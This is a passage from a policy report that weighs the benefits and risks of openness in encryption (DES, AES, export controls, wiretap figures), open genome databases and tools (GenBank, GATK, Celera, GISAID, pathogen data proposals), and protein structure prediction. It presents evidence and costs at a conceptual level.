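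The Federal Reserve had not separated electronic from paper costs for 1977 to 1982, so Leech and Chinworth applied ratios from 1997 and 1998 to those years. They estimated that an average large bank saved roughly $9,700 in 1977, from about 30,000 electronic deposits at 22 cents each and about 158,000 electronic withdrawals at 2 cents each. They added up the savings across all retail banks and assumed that, without NIST, the industry would have agreed on a standard three to six years later. They put the net benefit at $345 million for a three-year delay and $1.19 billion for a six-year delay, both valued as of 2000.

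Leech and Chinworth acknowledge that the late-1990s ratios exaggerate the savings, because electronic processing was relatively expensive when few people used it. The calculation also counts the savings on every electronic transaction, including every cash machine withdrawal, as a benefit of DES, although banks would surely have installed some machines without it. But it leaves out every industry except retail banking.

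The AES study produced a much larger figure, $250.6 billion. Leech and colleagues received 169 survey responses in 2018, of which 74 contained enough numbers to calculate a benefit. Respondents estimated, for example, how much more they would have spent on slower processing, or on making different encryption systems work together. With interest at 7 per cent a year, the benefits to these 74 come to about $3.6 billion in 2017. The researchers used a statistical model to predict the benefits to the other 95 from their industry and type of organisation, which raised the total to $8.9 billion.

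The last step multiplied that total by 28. For each of seven sectors, Leech and colleagues divided the respondents' benefits by their share of the sector's employees. In health care, 13 respondents employed 0.45 per cent of the workforce, and their $555 million became $124.4 billion, about half of the final figure. In the information sector, where respondents employed 58 per cent of the workforce, the same method gave only $1.9 billion. The largest part of the estimate therefore comes from the sector with the least evidence. The 13 health-care organisations were also not a random sample, because they chose to answer a survey sent with a note from NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser.

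Leech and colleagues consider $250.6 billion a conservative figure, because they left out sectors with fewer than ten respondents and many respondents could not put a number on every benefit. These omissions lower the estimate, but their effect could easily be smaller than the error from scaling up 13 answers by a factor of more than 200.

The estimated benefit depends heavily on what would have happened without NIST's standard. Leech and colleagues assume that several strong algorithms would have competed until about 2005. In *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), Bruce Schneier, whose textbook Phil Karn had tried to export, doubted that the benefits ran to billions of dollars. He argued that cryptographers would have produced other replacements for triple DES that people would have accepted and used. Schneier had helped to design Twofish, the substitute that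 survey respondents named most often. But only 19 per cent of respondents thought that industry would have settled on a single alternative, while about half expected different industries to choose different algorithms. Schneier still thought that a common, trusted algorithm was worth far more than it cost.

Neither study measured the benefit of ending the export controls. The connection is clearest for AES, because under the rules of the mid-1990s companies could not have freely exported ordinary products with 128-bit keys. Leech and colleagues used figures from fifteen suppliers to estimate how much AES had expanded their international sales, but did not publish that estimate separately. Much of the gain probably depended on the new rules.

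### Wiretaps and locked phones

The United States has unusually long records of the difficulties encryption causes investigators, because those difficulties were the main argument for keeping encryption weak at home. Every year the courts report how many wiretaps judges authorised in criminal cases and how often investigators encountered encryption in them. The reports exclude foreign intelligence, which was the NSA's main reason for wanting export controls.

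For more than a decade after 2000, encryption hardly affected these wiretaps. In 2013 *Wired* reported the first cases in which it had thwarted court-approved surveillance, according to Boing Boing (2013). The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) gives only seven state cases and six federal ones for 2015, and investigators decrypted two of the federal ones. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and the 2024 report show that the number of cases then rose steeply.

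| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption encountered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | about 2,280 | 608 | 27% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% |

In 2025 investigators encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps and failed to decrypt 486 of them. Those 486 were 28 per cent of all the wiretaps that judges authorised. The true share is probably higher, because prosecutors had sent no data on 329 authorised wiretaps. Excluding those raises the share to about 35 per cent.

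The count also misses wiretaps that investigators never requested. An FBI spokesman said in 2016 that agents had learned to recognise when they would probably encounter encryption and did not waste time on those cases (The Washington Times, 2016). That may partly explain why the number of wiretaps fell by 58 per cent in ten years, but there were other causes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts attributes part of the fall in 2025 to government shutdowns and to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases the year before.

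An investigation can also succeed when police cannot read a wiretap, because they may have informants, phone records or other messages. Wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of the year, 3 per cent more than the year before, although judges had authorised 24 per cent fewer wiretaps. The number of cases that collapsed because of encryption would be a better measure of the harm, but nobody publishes it.

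The FBI's figures for locked phones were much less reliable. For months its director, Christopher Wray, told audiences that investigators had been unable to open about 7,775 devices in the 2017 fiscal year, which he said was more than half of the smartphones the bureau had collected. In May 2018 the FBI admitted the figure was wrong. It had combined three databases and counted many phones more than once, according to WLRN (2018). *The Washington Post* put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000, and 9to5Mac's *FBI ‘repeatedly’ overstated the number of devices it couldn’t access* mentions one internal estimate of 1,200. Officials gave no corrected figure when they admitted the mistake, the Associated Press reported. Three years earlier Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had conceded that the bureau had "done a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps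 Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015).

The old export controls would not have applied to a phone that an American suspect bought in an American shop, but they could have affected it indirectly by leading manufacturers to sell one weak version everywhere, as in the 1990s. Apple and Google are American companies with customers around the world, so this effect could have been large. Anyone who distrusted the built-in encryption could have installed a free or foreign program, but many suspects would probably have used whatever came with the phone. The controls might therefore have kept some of the 486 wiretaps readable, but only by making everyone else's phones easier for thieves and foreign governments to read. The steep rise began once ordinary products came with strong encryption, which fits the National Research Council's warning about built-in encryption.

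### Why encryption favours the person with the key

Strong encryption takes little computing to use and an enormous amount to break. AES scrambles each block of data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key. The longer key means 40 per cent more scrambling for the user's computer, but it gives someone trying every key 2¹²⁸ times as many to try, a number with 39 digits. On current hardware AES is also about six times faster than triple DES, so users who switched got better protection for less computing.

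Publishing the algorithm helps defenders too. Anyone who reads the AES specification can learn to encrypt their own messages but gains no practical way to read other people's, because the secrecy depends entirely on the key. NIST chose the algorithm through an open competition in which cryptographers around the world tried to break fifteen candidates. They found serious flaws in some before any bank or hospital depended on them. Two Belgians designed the winner, which helped it gain acceptance outside the United States.

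But encryption protects whoever holds the key, and sometimes that is an attacker. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can demand money to unlock them. In a typical design, the program creates a symmetric key on the victim's computer, encrypts the files with it, encrypts that key with the attacker's public key, and erases the unencrypted copy of the key. Only the attacker's private key can then recover the files, and it never has to leave the attacker's machine. PGP protects an email in much the same way, except that the intended recipient holds the private key.

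A 40-bit limit would have defeated this scheme if criminals had obeyed it, because victims could have searched for the key themselves. But extortionists do not apply for export licences or have products that a government can hold back, and strong free and foreign programs were easy to find by the late 1990s. Export controls would therefore have prevented little or no ransomware, so the total that victims pay is a poor measure of the harm from ending the controls. Extortionists find it harder to break into a victim's network and collect the money without being caught than to obtain encryption. Defenders can patch their systems to keep intruders out, and a recent backup that the intruder cannot reach makes the encryption much less damaging. Extortionists may also steal files and threaten to publish them. Victims who have already encrypted those files are better protected, provided that the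 thief has not obtained the key as well.

Criminals also bought encryption for their own conversations. EncroChat, a European service, sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and many of its customers belonged to organised crime. In 2020 police in France and the Netherlands got into the network by planting software on the handsets. This let them read messages without breaking the encryption, because a message has to be readable on the sender's and recipient's phones. American export controls would hardly have stopped a European company from selling such phones, since the methods were public and programmers outside the United States could implement them.

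Encryption also gives no protection when someone else holds a readable copy. Whittaker describes Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison after helping her daughter obtain an abortion. Meta, which owns Facebook, gave police their messages, which were key evidence in convicting both. Meta could do this because the messages were not end-to-end encrypted, which would have allowed only the sender and recipient to read them.

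### The dispute over what the 1990s achieved

In a report for the think tank New America, Kehl and colleagues treat the end of the controls as proof that the advocates of strong encryption were right. Whittaker disagrees. In her February 2024 keynote to the Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium, she calls the reform a win "at least in a narrow sense" but argues that it traded privacy for encryption.

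Her argument begins with the government's wish for a commercial internet. Shops and banks could not work online without encryption, so companies wanted the same change in the law as privacy campaigners. But in 1997, two years before the White House announced its reform, the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and did not limit private companies' surveillance of their users. Companies then encrypted payments quickly, while the large email providers left programs like PGP out of their standard service. They kept collecting data that they could read, and governments could ask them for it.

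Whittaker suspects that officials gave up control of encryption partly because they could now get information from companies instead, though she concedes, "I have no hard proof here". She concludes that campaigners cannot repeat the approach of the 1990s, when they saw the government as the only threat and left companies to decide whose data to protect.

In October 2024, Daniel Bernstein, who had sued the government over the controls, published a reply called *The sins of the 90s*, "questioning a puzzling claim about mass surveillance" (Bernstein, 2024). According to an AI-generated summary of the essay, his main objection is that Whittaker gives no mechanism or evidence for the claim that freeing encryption enabled corporate surveillance. Companies and governments had collected and shared personal data long before, and Facebook grew while its connections were still unencrypted.

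The Facebook example is strong because a website can record what its visitors do whether or not the connection is encrypted. The old rules also let Americans use any encryption at home and let banks export it for payments, so an advertising industry built on personal data could probably have grown up under them. Whittaker's best reply is that secure payments made the whole commercial internet larger, including advertising. That is plausible, but it makes encryption only one of many conditions for the industry's growth, and it doesn't show that keeping the controls would have protected anyone's privacy. The government could have lifted the controls and restricted data collection at the same time.

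Her narrower claim still holds despite the objection. The right to use strong encryption does not by itself give people privacy, as the Burgess case illustrates well. Kehl and colleagues argue convincingly that commerce needed strong encryption, but the wiretap figures show that the officials' fears also had some basis.

The largest benefit that the reformers promised was protection from theft and spying, but nobody has measured it. Courts count the wiretaps that encryption defeats, but no agency can count the passwords and medical records that thieves failed to read. Leech and colleagues came closest by estimating how many data breaches AES had prevented. They asked companies how many breaches they had suffered and whether using more algorithms would lead to more breaches. They then assumed that breaches would rise linearly with the number of algorithms, and multiplied the result by an average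 cost per breach. Their estimate therefore depends partly on what companies believed about complexity. The case that encryption prevents theft rests on what attackers can and cannot do. A single computer could find a 40-bit key in 1996, while Leech and colleagues knew of no successful attack on AES itself up to 2016.

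## Open genome databases and analysis pipelines

Genome data spread largely because governments paid for it and required scientists to share it, whereas strong encryption spread despite the US government's efforts to restrict it. Economists have also carefully estimated the harm done by restrictions in genetics, by comparing genes and laboratory mice that anyone could use with similar ones that came with conditions. The encryption debate lacked such estimates. The harms of openness are harder to estimate. Public databases contain the genomes of dangerous pathogens and DNA data from volunteers whom a skilled analyst can sometimes identify.

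### From raw reads to a list of variants

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, which biologists write with the letters A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, but the most common sequencing machines read only short fragments. A pipeline is a series of programs that turns those fragments into something a doctor or scientist can use, with each program working on the output of the one before.

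Suppose a hospital sequences the DNA of a patient with an unexplained heart condition. The machine produces about 600 million reads of 150 letters each, enough to cover every position in the genome 30 times on average. It also gives each letter a quality score that estimates the chance it is wrong. One program removes the worst reads. Another finds where each remaining read best fits on a standard human sequence, called a reference genome. A third marks reads that are copies of the same fragment, so that a single error is not counted several times.

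A program called a variant caller then examines each position. Suppose the reference has an A at one position, and of the 30 reads that cover it, 16 show A and 14 show G. The patient has two copies of this position, one from each parent. If both are A, 14 reads must be wrong. With a 1 per cent chance of error per letter, the probability of these readings is 0.99¹⁶ × 0.01¹⁴, or roughly 10⁻²⁸. If one copy is A and the other G, each read is equally likely to show either letter, and the probability is 0.5³⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁹. A mixed pair fits the reads about ten billion billion times better, so the program reports a variant. If only one read had shown G, two As and one misread would have fitted about eight million times better than a mixed pair.

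A typical person's list contains four to five million differences from the reference, nearly all harmless. The last programs in the pipeline compare the list with public databases of known variants, so a geneticist can concentrate on the few that might explain the patient's illness. The software would be of little use to the patient without those databases.

### Free tools and their users

GenBank, which the US government supports, has collected DNA sequences since 1982 and exchanges them with partner databases in Europe and Japan. Their shared release of June 2024 contained 4.6 billion sequences and 31.9 trillion bases, according to *DDBJ update in 2024*. Anyone can download them without registering.

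A scientist who finds an unfamiliar gene can search GenBank for similar ones with BLAST, a program from 1990. BLAST looks for short matching stretches and extends only those, because comparing the whole gene with every entry would take too long. The US government distributes the program in the public domain, and the article that introduced it is among the most cited in science.

Galaxy, which dates from 2005, lets scientists run nearly 11,000 analysis tools through a web browser, so they need neither programming skills nor a powerful computer. *Galaxy for accessible, reproducible, and collaborative data analyses* (Afgan, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 650,000 registered users. In an average month, about 20,000 of them, or 3 per cent, are active, and they run about two million jobs. Bioconductor serves people who can program, with more than 2,000 free packages for the statistical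 language R. Both projects use open-source licences.

That is normal in the field. *A data-supported history of bioinformatics tools* (2018) found commercial licences for only 270 of the 7,838 programs whose terms were known, or 3.4 per cent. It also found that about 36 per cent of the tools in its database had appeared in a journal article that nobody had cited, so free release does not guarantee use.

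The Genome Analysis Toolkit (GATK), a leading variant caller from the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, began as open source, became restricted and then opened again. In July 2012 the institute kept the old functions open and charged companies for new ones, but let academics use the new ones free for non-commercial work. A programmer complained in a 2013 blog post, *Free for non commercial academic use*, that the new functions came without source code. Anthony Philippakis, the institute's chief data officer, later wrote that users could always see the source. The two accounts may refer to different years.

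Philippakis explained that the Broad Institute had turned to licensing GATK because more users wanted help than its staff could support. It first tried an outside vendor, then sold licences itself. It gave up paid licensing because vendors lacked the expertise, the licence kept users from modifying and sharing the code, and cloud services had made the software easier to install. In January 2018 it released GATK4, free for academic and commercial research (Broad Institute, 2018). GATK already had more than 45,000 users in May 2017, before that release, according to *Genome Analysis Toolkit 4 (GATK4) released as open source resource* (2017). The restricted terms had not stopped it from becoming the industry standard, presumably because most academics paid nothing.

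### The Bermuda rules and Celera's contract

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to sequence human DNA, began in 1990. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequence on an open website within 24 hours. The previous US policy had allowed six months. Laboratories that broke the rules could expect it to hurt their next grant applications. The stated purpose was to encourage research and maximise the benefit to society, though the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg argues that the rules also aimed to discourage gene patents.

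Celera, a private company, began sequencing the human genome in 1998, in competition with the public project. It published an incomplete draft in February 2001 and then stopped sequencing. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. In the meantime, Celera's contract covered the genes that only Celera had sequenced. The economist Heidi Williams (2012) used this as a natural experiment in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*.

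Under Celera's contract, anyone could view the genome data for free, and academics could use them for non-commercial research and publish the results. But users could not pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Pharmaceutical companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although they knew the same data would be free within about two years. Celera's founder, Craig Venter, said they "didn't want to wait for it".

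### What the contract cost

Williams compared 1,682 genes that were initially under Celera's contract with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001. She took data on publications and on known links between genes and traits, such as diseases, from a standard catalogue of human genetics, and the list of genes with diagnostic tests from a voluntary directory of laboratories. The last column of the table, calculated from her estimates, shows the gap that remained after she adjusted for differences between the genes.

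| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes | Adjusted gap, as a share of the average for all genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 12–15% |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 28–35% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17–21% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22–23% |

The unadjusted gaps overstate the effect of the contract because part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one for Huntington's disease, leaving Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore adjusted for how many articles scientists had published about each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000 and, in one version, also for its location in the genome. She estimates that later research and products fell by about 20 to 30 per cent. That range fairly summarises the four outcomes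 together, but the adjusted fall in publications was smaller.

She also compared each gene with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference in how promising the genes were. A gene had 0.11 fewer publications a year while it was under Celera's contract, a gap equal to about 45 per cent of the average. Publications rose in the first year after the gene became free.

Her cleanest test used only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications on a gene did not predict which year it was re-sequenced. Publications on the later group soon caught up. But for years afterwards scientists knew less about what those genes did, and the shortfall was consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research.

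Williams suggests several reasons why such a short restriction mattered. A firm that wanted a licence had to reveal its idea to Celera, which could then develop the idea itself. Some academics were also unsure what the contract allowed, and one told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. If such doubts were common, a restriction meant for companies also slowed university research.

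The study estimates only the effect of Celera's contract, not the effect of the company's existence. The public project moved its planned finish from 2005 to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers credited the competition. Celera may have brought genetic research forward overall, even though its contract held back work on particular genes. Researchers may also have switched from Celera's genes to others, in which case the total loss of research was smaller than the gap between the two groups of genes.

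Gene patents seem to have done less damage. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications and found that patents had no important average effect on later research or investment. A likely reason is that a patent application publishes the sequence, whereas Celera's users had to accept a contract before they could see it. The figure of 20 to 30 per cent therefore does not apply to restrictions in general.

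### From mice to software

A study of laboratory mice supports Williams's result with a different method. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and set strict conditions on academic use. It signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1998 and 1999 that gave academics a free licence and dropped its claims on their later discoveries. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, would distribute the mice.

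Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, traced 2,171 engineered or naturally mutated mice, each first described in a scientific article. The agreements covered 130 of them. The researchers compared how citations of the articles on those 130 mice changed after the agreements with how citations of the other articles changed over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all mouse research, provided that both groups would otherwise have developed alike. Citations of the articles on the newly opened mice rose by about 30 per cent relative to the rest. The gain was 22 per cent in the first three years after an adjustment period and 43 per cent later.

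Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited the mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while the 13 per cent rise among previous users could have been due to chance. The citing articles also covered a wider range of subjects. The published version of the study, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016), found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, although weaker rights might be expected to discourage it.

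Data resemble software more closely than mice do. Copying a sequence or a program costs almost nothing, but somebody has to breed and ship a mouse, so some of the gain in citations may be due to better supply. Unlike data, however, a program needs maintenance and user support, as the Broad Institute discovered. Programmers can also often write a substitute for a restricted program, whereas researchers who needed a restricted gene sequence in 2001 had to pay Celera, sequence the gene again or wait. Restricting software should therefore do less harm than restricting data where good alternatives exist, and about as much where they do not.

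Conditions on use can affect even people who are formally exempt from them, and this is probably the lesson that carries over best to AI model weights. Celera let academics use its data without paying, as the Broad Institute later did with GATK, but research on Celera's genes still suffered. This suggests that a vague non-commercial clause on an open-weight model could put off university users the developer meant to help. Neither study measured misuse, so they can inform only one side of a decision about release.

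### Tracking SARS-CoV-2

The COVID-19 pandemic was the most demanding test of open tools. China reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases to the World Health Organization at the end of December 2019. *Building up a genomic surveillance platform for SARS-CoV-2* recounts that the first genome of the new virus, SARS-CoV-2, was available to scientists within ten days, and that they used it to develop diagnostic tests. Moderna had settled the sequence for its vaccine by 13 January 2020.

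The virus mutates as it spreads, so the genomes from different patients form a family tree. Nextstrain, an open-source program, draws these trees and updates them as laboratories submit new genomes. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* calls it the most widely used tool for this work. Another program, pangolin, assigns each genome to a named lineage, so health officials in different countries can tell whether they are dealing with the same variant. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, South African scientists uploaded genomes of a new variant, later called Omicron, in November 2021 and learned that Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same one.

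By March 2021, laboratories had shared more than 700,000 SARS-CoV-2 genomes through GISAID, the largest database of these genomes. The total had reached 1.8 million, from over 180 countries, when *Assignment of epidemiological lineages in an emerging pandemic using the pangolin tool* appeared later that year, and it eventually passed 17 million. During the earlier Ebola and Zika epidemics, scientists did much less sequencing, often retrospectively.

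Every country could download the same free programs, but laboratories, machines and trained staff were much less evenly distributed. *Global disparities in SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance* examined 189 countries over the first two years of the pandemic and found that 78 per cent of high-income countries sequenced more than 0.5 per cent of their cases, compared with 42 per cent of poorer ones. High-income countries submitted about a quarter of their genomes within 21 days, while the others submitted only 5 per cent.

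GISAID is also less open than GenBank, because its users must identify themselves, accept its terms and agree not to pass the data on. Scientists complained about this early in the pandemic. *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) describes a developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who wanted to add mutations to a free genome browser and applied for a data feed in December 2020.

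On 1 October 2025, GISAID stopped updating the file that Nextstrain had relied on since early 2020. In *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, Bedford and Neher (2025) write that GISAID first cited limited resources and said too few people downloaded the data packages Nextstrain prepared. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's program itself and send back the results, but Bedford and Neher declined because they change their methods continuously and wanted to keep their analyses independent.

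GISAID gives a different account in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026). It says it offered to support all 56 trees the developer wanted and that the developer never followed up. It accuses the makers of some other tools of breaking their agreements, in one case by letting anonymous users download details of more than 17 million viruses. It argues that its terms protect the laboratories that submit data. Such protection may well have persuaded some countries to share genomes they would otherwise have withheld. GISAID held more than 16 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes when GenBank and its partners held over 8 million, according to *Trends and impacts of SARS-CoV-2 genome sharing*.

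Bedford and Neher (2026) reported that by February 2026 the analyses that depended on GISAID were on hold indefinitely, while those based on GenBank still appeared every week. The GenBank versions cover fewer countries, because many submit mainly to GISAID. Nextstrain's developers still had their program and access to the public data, but they could not replace the GISAID feed. The pandemic is therefore clearer evidence for open software than for unrestricted data. Most of the genomes came through a database with conditions, but those conditions also left public tools dependent on one organisation's decisions.

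### Pathogen genomes and the 2004 review

GenBank also contains the genomes of pathogens that a terrorist might want to use. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, officials and scientists asked whether such data should stay public. The National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004) recommended no change and supported rapid, unrestricted access to the sequences, to notes on what the genes do, and to online tools for analysing them. Existing rules could still keep some sequences secret, for example when they came from a criminal investigation.

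The committee's main reason was that defenders needed the data to develop tests, drugs and vaccines, which work against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. The committee's chair, the microbiologist Stanley Falkow, said that free exchange offered much more than "some kind of restriction or registration" (Russo, in *NRC wants genome data unfettered*). Registration is a much weaker measure than secrecy, and GISAID collected millions of genomes during the pandemic while requiring it. This weakens the argument that registration necessarily stops scientists from sharing, though the pandemic also provided examples of the friction that Falkow wanted to avoid.

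In October 2005 scientists published the full genome of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, and described experiments with a reconstructed version. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called the publication "extremely foolish" in a newspaper article that Boing Boing (2005) excerpted. They argued that making the virus from its sequence would be easier than making an atomic bomb from its design, because it would require no rare material such as plutonium, but they admitted that it would still be difficult.

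Before publishing the experiments, *Science* consulted the heads of three US health agencies or offices, who all thought that the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that a new biosecurity board examine the work. The board unanimously recommended publishing it in full, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said that *Science* could and would have published it whatever the board recommended, because US policy allowed research to be published unless the government had classified it (FAS), so the board's review was only advisory.

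In 2017 news emerged that a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA ordered from a company. The journal *PLOS ONE* published the work in January 2018. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that safer vaccines already existed and that the article might help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. The horsepox genome had been public for years and had not changed, but improvements in DNA synthesis had made it more sensitive. Whether data are safe to publish depends on the other tools available, and those tools can improve after it is too late to withdraw the data.

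### Re-identification and genetic surveillance

Documented misuse of genetic data has mostly involved privacy and policing. Removing the name from a DNA record does not make it anonymous. At a position where half of all copies have A and half have G, a quarter of people have AA, half have AG and a quarter have GG, so two unrelated people match with a probability of 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375. Over 30 such positions that vary independently, the probability of a full match is 0.375³⁰, or about one in six trillion. A person's genome contains millions of variants, so anyone who has a named sample from the same person can easily identify whose record it is.

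In 2008 a team led by Nils Homer showed that even a study's summary statistics could be used to tell whether a particular person had taken part, provided one had that person's DNA. The NIH promptly removed similar data from public view. In 2013 Yaniv Erlich and colleagues identified nearly 50 people from supposedly anonymous genomes. They used free genealogy websites to infer surnames from the men's DNA, then combined the surnames with ages, places of residence and other public records.

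In both cases researchers were testing the protection, so their work shows that identification is possible but doesn't show a pattern of harm. The true number of cases is hard to establish because victims might never learn that someone had identified them. Judd (2026) notes that when a government combines databases, records that pose little risk individually can expose volunteers.

Police have used open genetic data to identify suspects. In 2018 investigators in California uploaded crime-scene DNA to GEDmatch, a genealogy website, and found distant relatives of Joseph DeAngelo, the man responsible for a series of murders and rapes in the 1970s and 1980s. He later pleaded guilty. Many people would count this as a benefit, but DeAngelo, like most of the people such a search can now find, had never uploaded his DNA. In 2019 GEDmatch began requiring users' permission before including them in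 police searches.

China's treatment of the Uyghurs is far more troubling. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that authorities in Xinjiang were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65, often alongside fingerprints and iris scans. Two years later, *The New York Times* reported that Chinese police scientists had compared Uyghur DNA with samples from around the world provided by a Yale geneticist, and had used equipment from an American company. Openness among scientists therefore helped a surveillance programme somewhat.

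How much it added is less clear. Police databases usually identify people by a few dozen positions in the genome, which commercial kits can read without a pipeline like the hospital's. China also has its own sequencing industry and can compel people to give samples. Restricting GATK or GenBank would hardly have stopped the work. Withholding the reference samples or the equipment might have delayed it somewhat, because they were harder to replace.

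### New limits on genomic data

The United States now treats human genomic data partly as a national security issue. In April 2025 the NIH stopped institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using its controlled-access databases, which hold human data for approved researchers. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month bans or restricts transactions that would give those countries bulk personal data about Americans. For human genomes, "bulk" means data on more than 100 people.

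These rules don't affect data that are already public. They can make it harder for a foreign government to add to its collection, but they also exclude ordinary scientists in the listed countries. Williams measured how much Celera's contract harmed research, but nobody has yet done the same for these rules.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), the main proposal of 2026 for pathogen data, divides biological data into five levels. Level 0, which contains the vast majority, would have no restrictions. Higher levels cover data from which an AI model could learn more about dangerous viruses, and Level 4 covers changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. The restrictions on higher levels would apply only to new data. They would affect an estimated 1 per cent of data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The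 Cognitive Revolution with one of the proposal's authors.

For the more sensitive levels, Bloomfield and colleagues favour trusted research environments. An approved scientist sends a program to a secure computer, the program runs on the data there, and staff check the results before releasing them. The scientist never receives a copy of the data. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records. Training a large AI model in such an environment would be harder, because it needs far more computing power and the trained model might reveal the data.

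The proposal responds to AI models of biology, which the next section covers. Developers left viral data out of the training of two such models, and both did worse on tasks involving viruses. When researchers further trained one of them, Evo 2, on sequences from viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting such sequences. Leaving data out of an open-weight model therefore offers limited protection as long as anyone can get the same data elsewhere and train the model on it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data could make it safer to release models openly. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would instead control access to the riskier models.

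Bloomfield and colleagues point out a weakness in their own scheme. It puts the tightest limits on experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour because it assumes that a model cannot learn this link from sequences alone. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and if they become good at it, the scheme's levels will need revision. Jaime Yassif of NTI leaves open whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to go further.

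The restrictions could also delay access to data during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone must first decide that the outbreak is significant, and sequences are most valuable in the earliest days. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about the first weeks of 2020. Under the proposed definitions, even an ordinary SARS-CoV-2 genome would have been at least Level 1. A two-week wait for an exemption would have been longer than scientists took to produce and share the first sequence. The rule would work better if new outbreak data were exempt from the start and officials had to justify any restriction.

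### The missing attacks

No publicly known attack has used a pathogen that someone built from a database sequence. The record is shorter than GenBank's age suggests, because scientists first made an infectious virus from its published sequence in 2002. Twenty-four years without such an attack can rule out only a yearly risk above about 12 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence).

The need for laboratory skill explains much of the lack of known attacks using public genome data. A sequence gives the order of the letters in a genome but not the practical knowledge needed to make, grow and spread a pathogen. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known casualties. Many companies also screen orders for synthetic DNA. So far, these obstacles seem to have protected the public more than any control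 on data could have.

The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, using bacteria from his own workplace. He already had the skill and the material, so closing GenBank would have made no difference. Restricting access to sequences could matter most for people who now have neither but could acquire the skill more easily with better equipment or AI assistance. Past cases provide very little information about such people.

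## Protein prediction and design software: AlphaFold and its successors

Genome databases contain the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, but until recently biologists knew the shapes of very few of them. AI programs can now predict most of those shapes, and related programs design proteins that do not exist in nature. The best-known predictor, AlphaFold, is useful evidence about release policy because its maker, Google DeepMind, gave away one version in 2021 but initially withheld the next version in 2024.

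### From a chain of amino acids to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily work out the order of the amino acids, because DNA encodes it. Finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). In about fifty years, laboratories published the shapes of roughly 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1 per cent of those whose amino acid order was known.

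A computer cannot find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. A chain of only 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and checking them all at 10¹³ a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold 2 avoids this search mainly by comparing related proteins from many species. If position 80 in the chain differs between two species whenever position 12 does, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one would have spoiled the fit. AlphaFold 2 combines many such clues with patterns from known structures, and gives each part of its prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100.

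Since 1994 a competition called CASP has tested prediction programs every two years on proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. Its organisers treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equal in accuracy to an experiment. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

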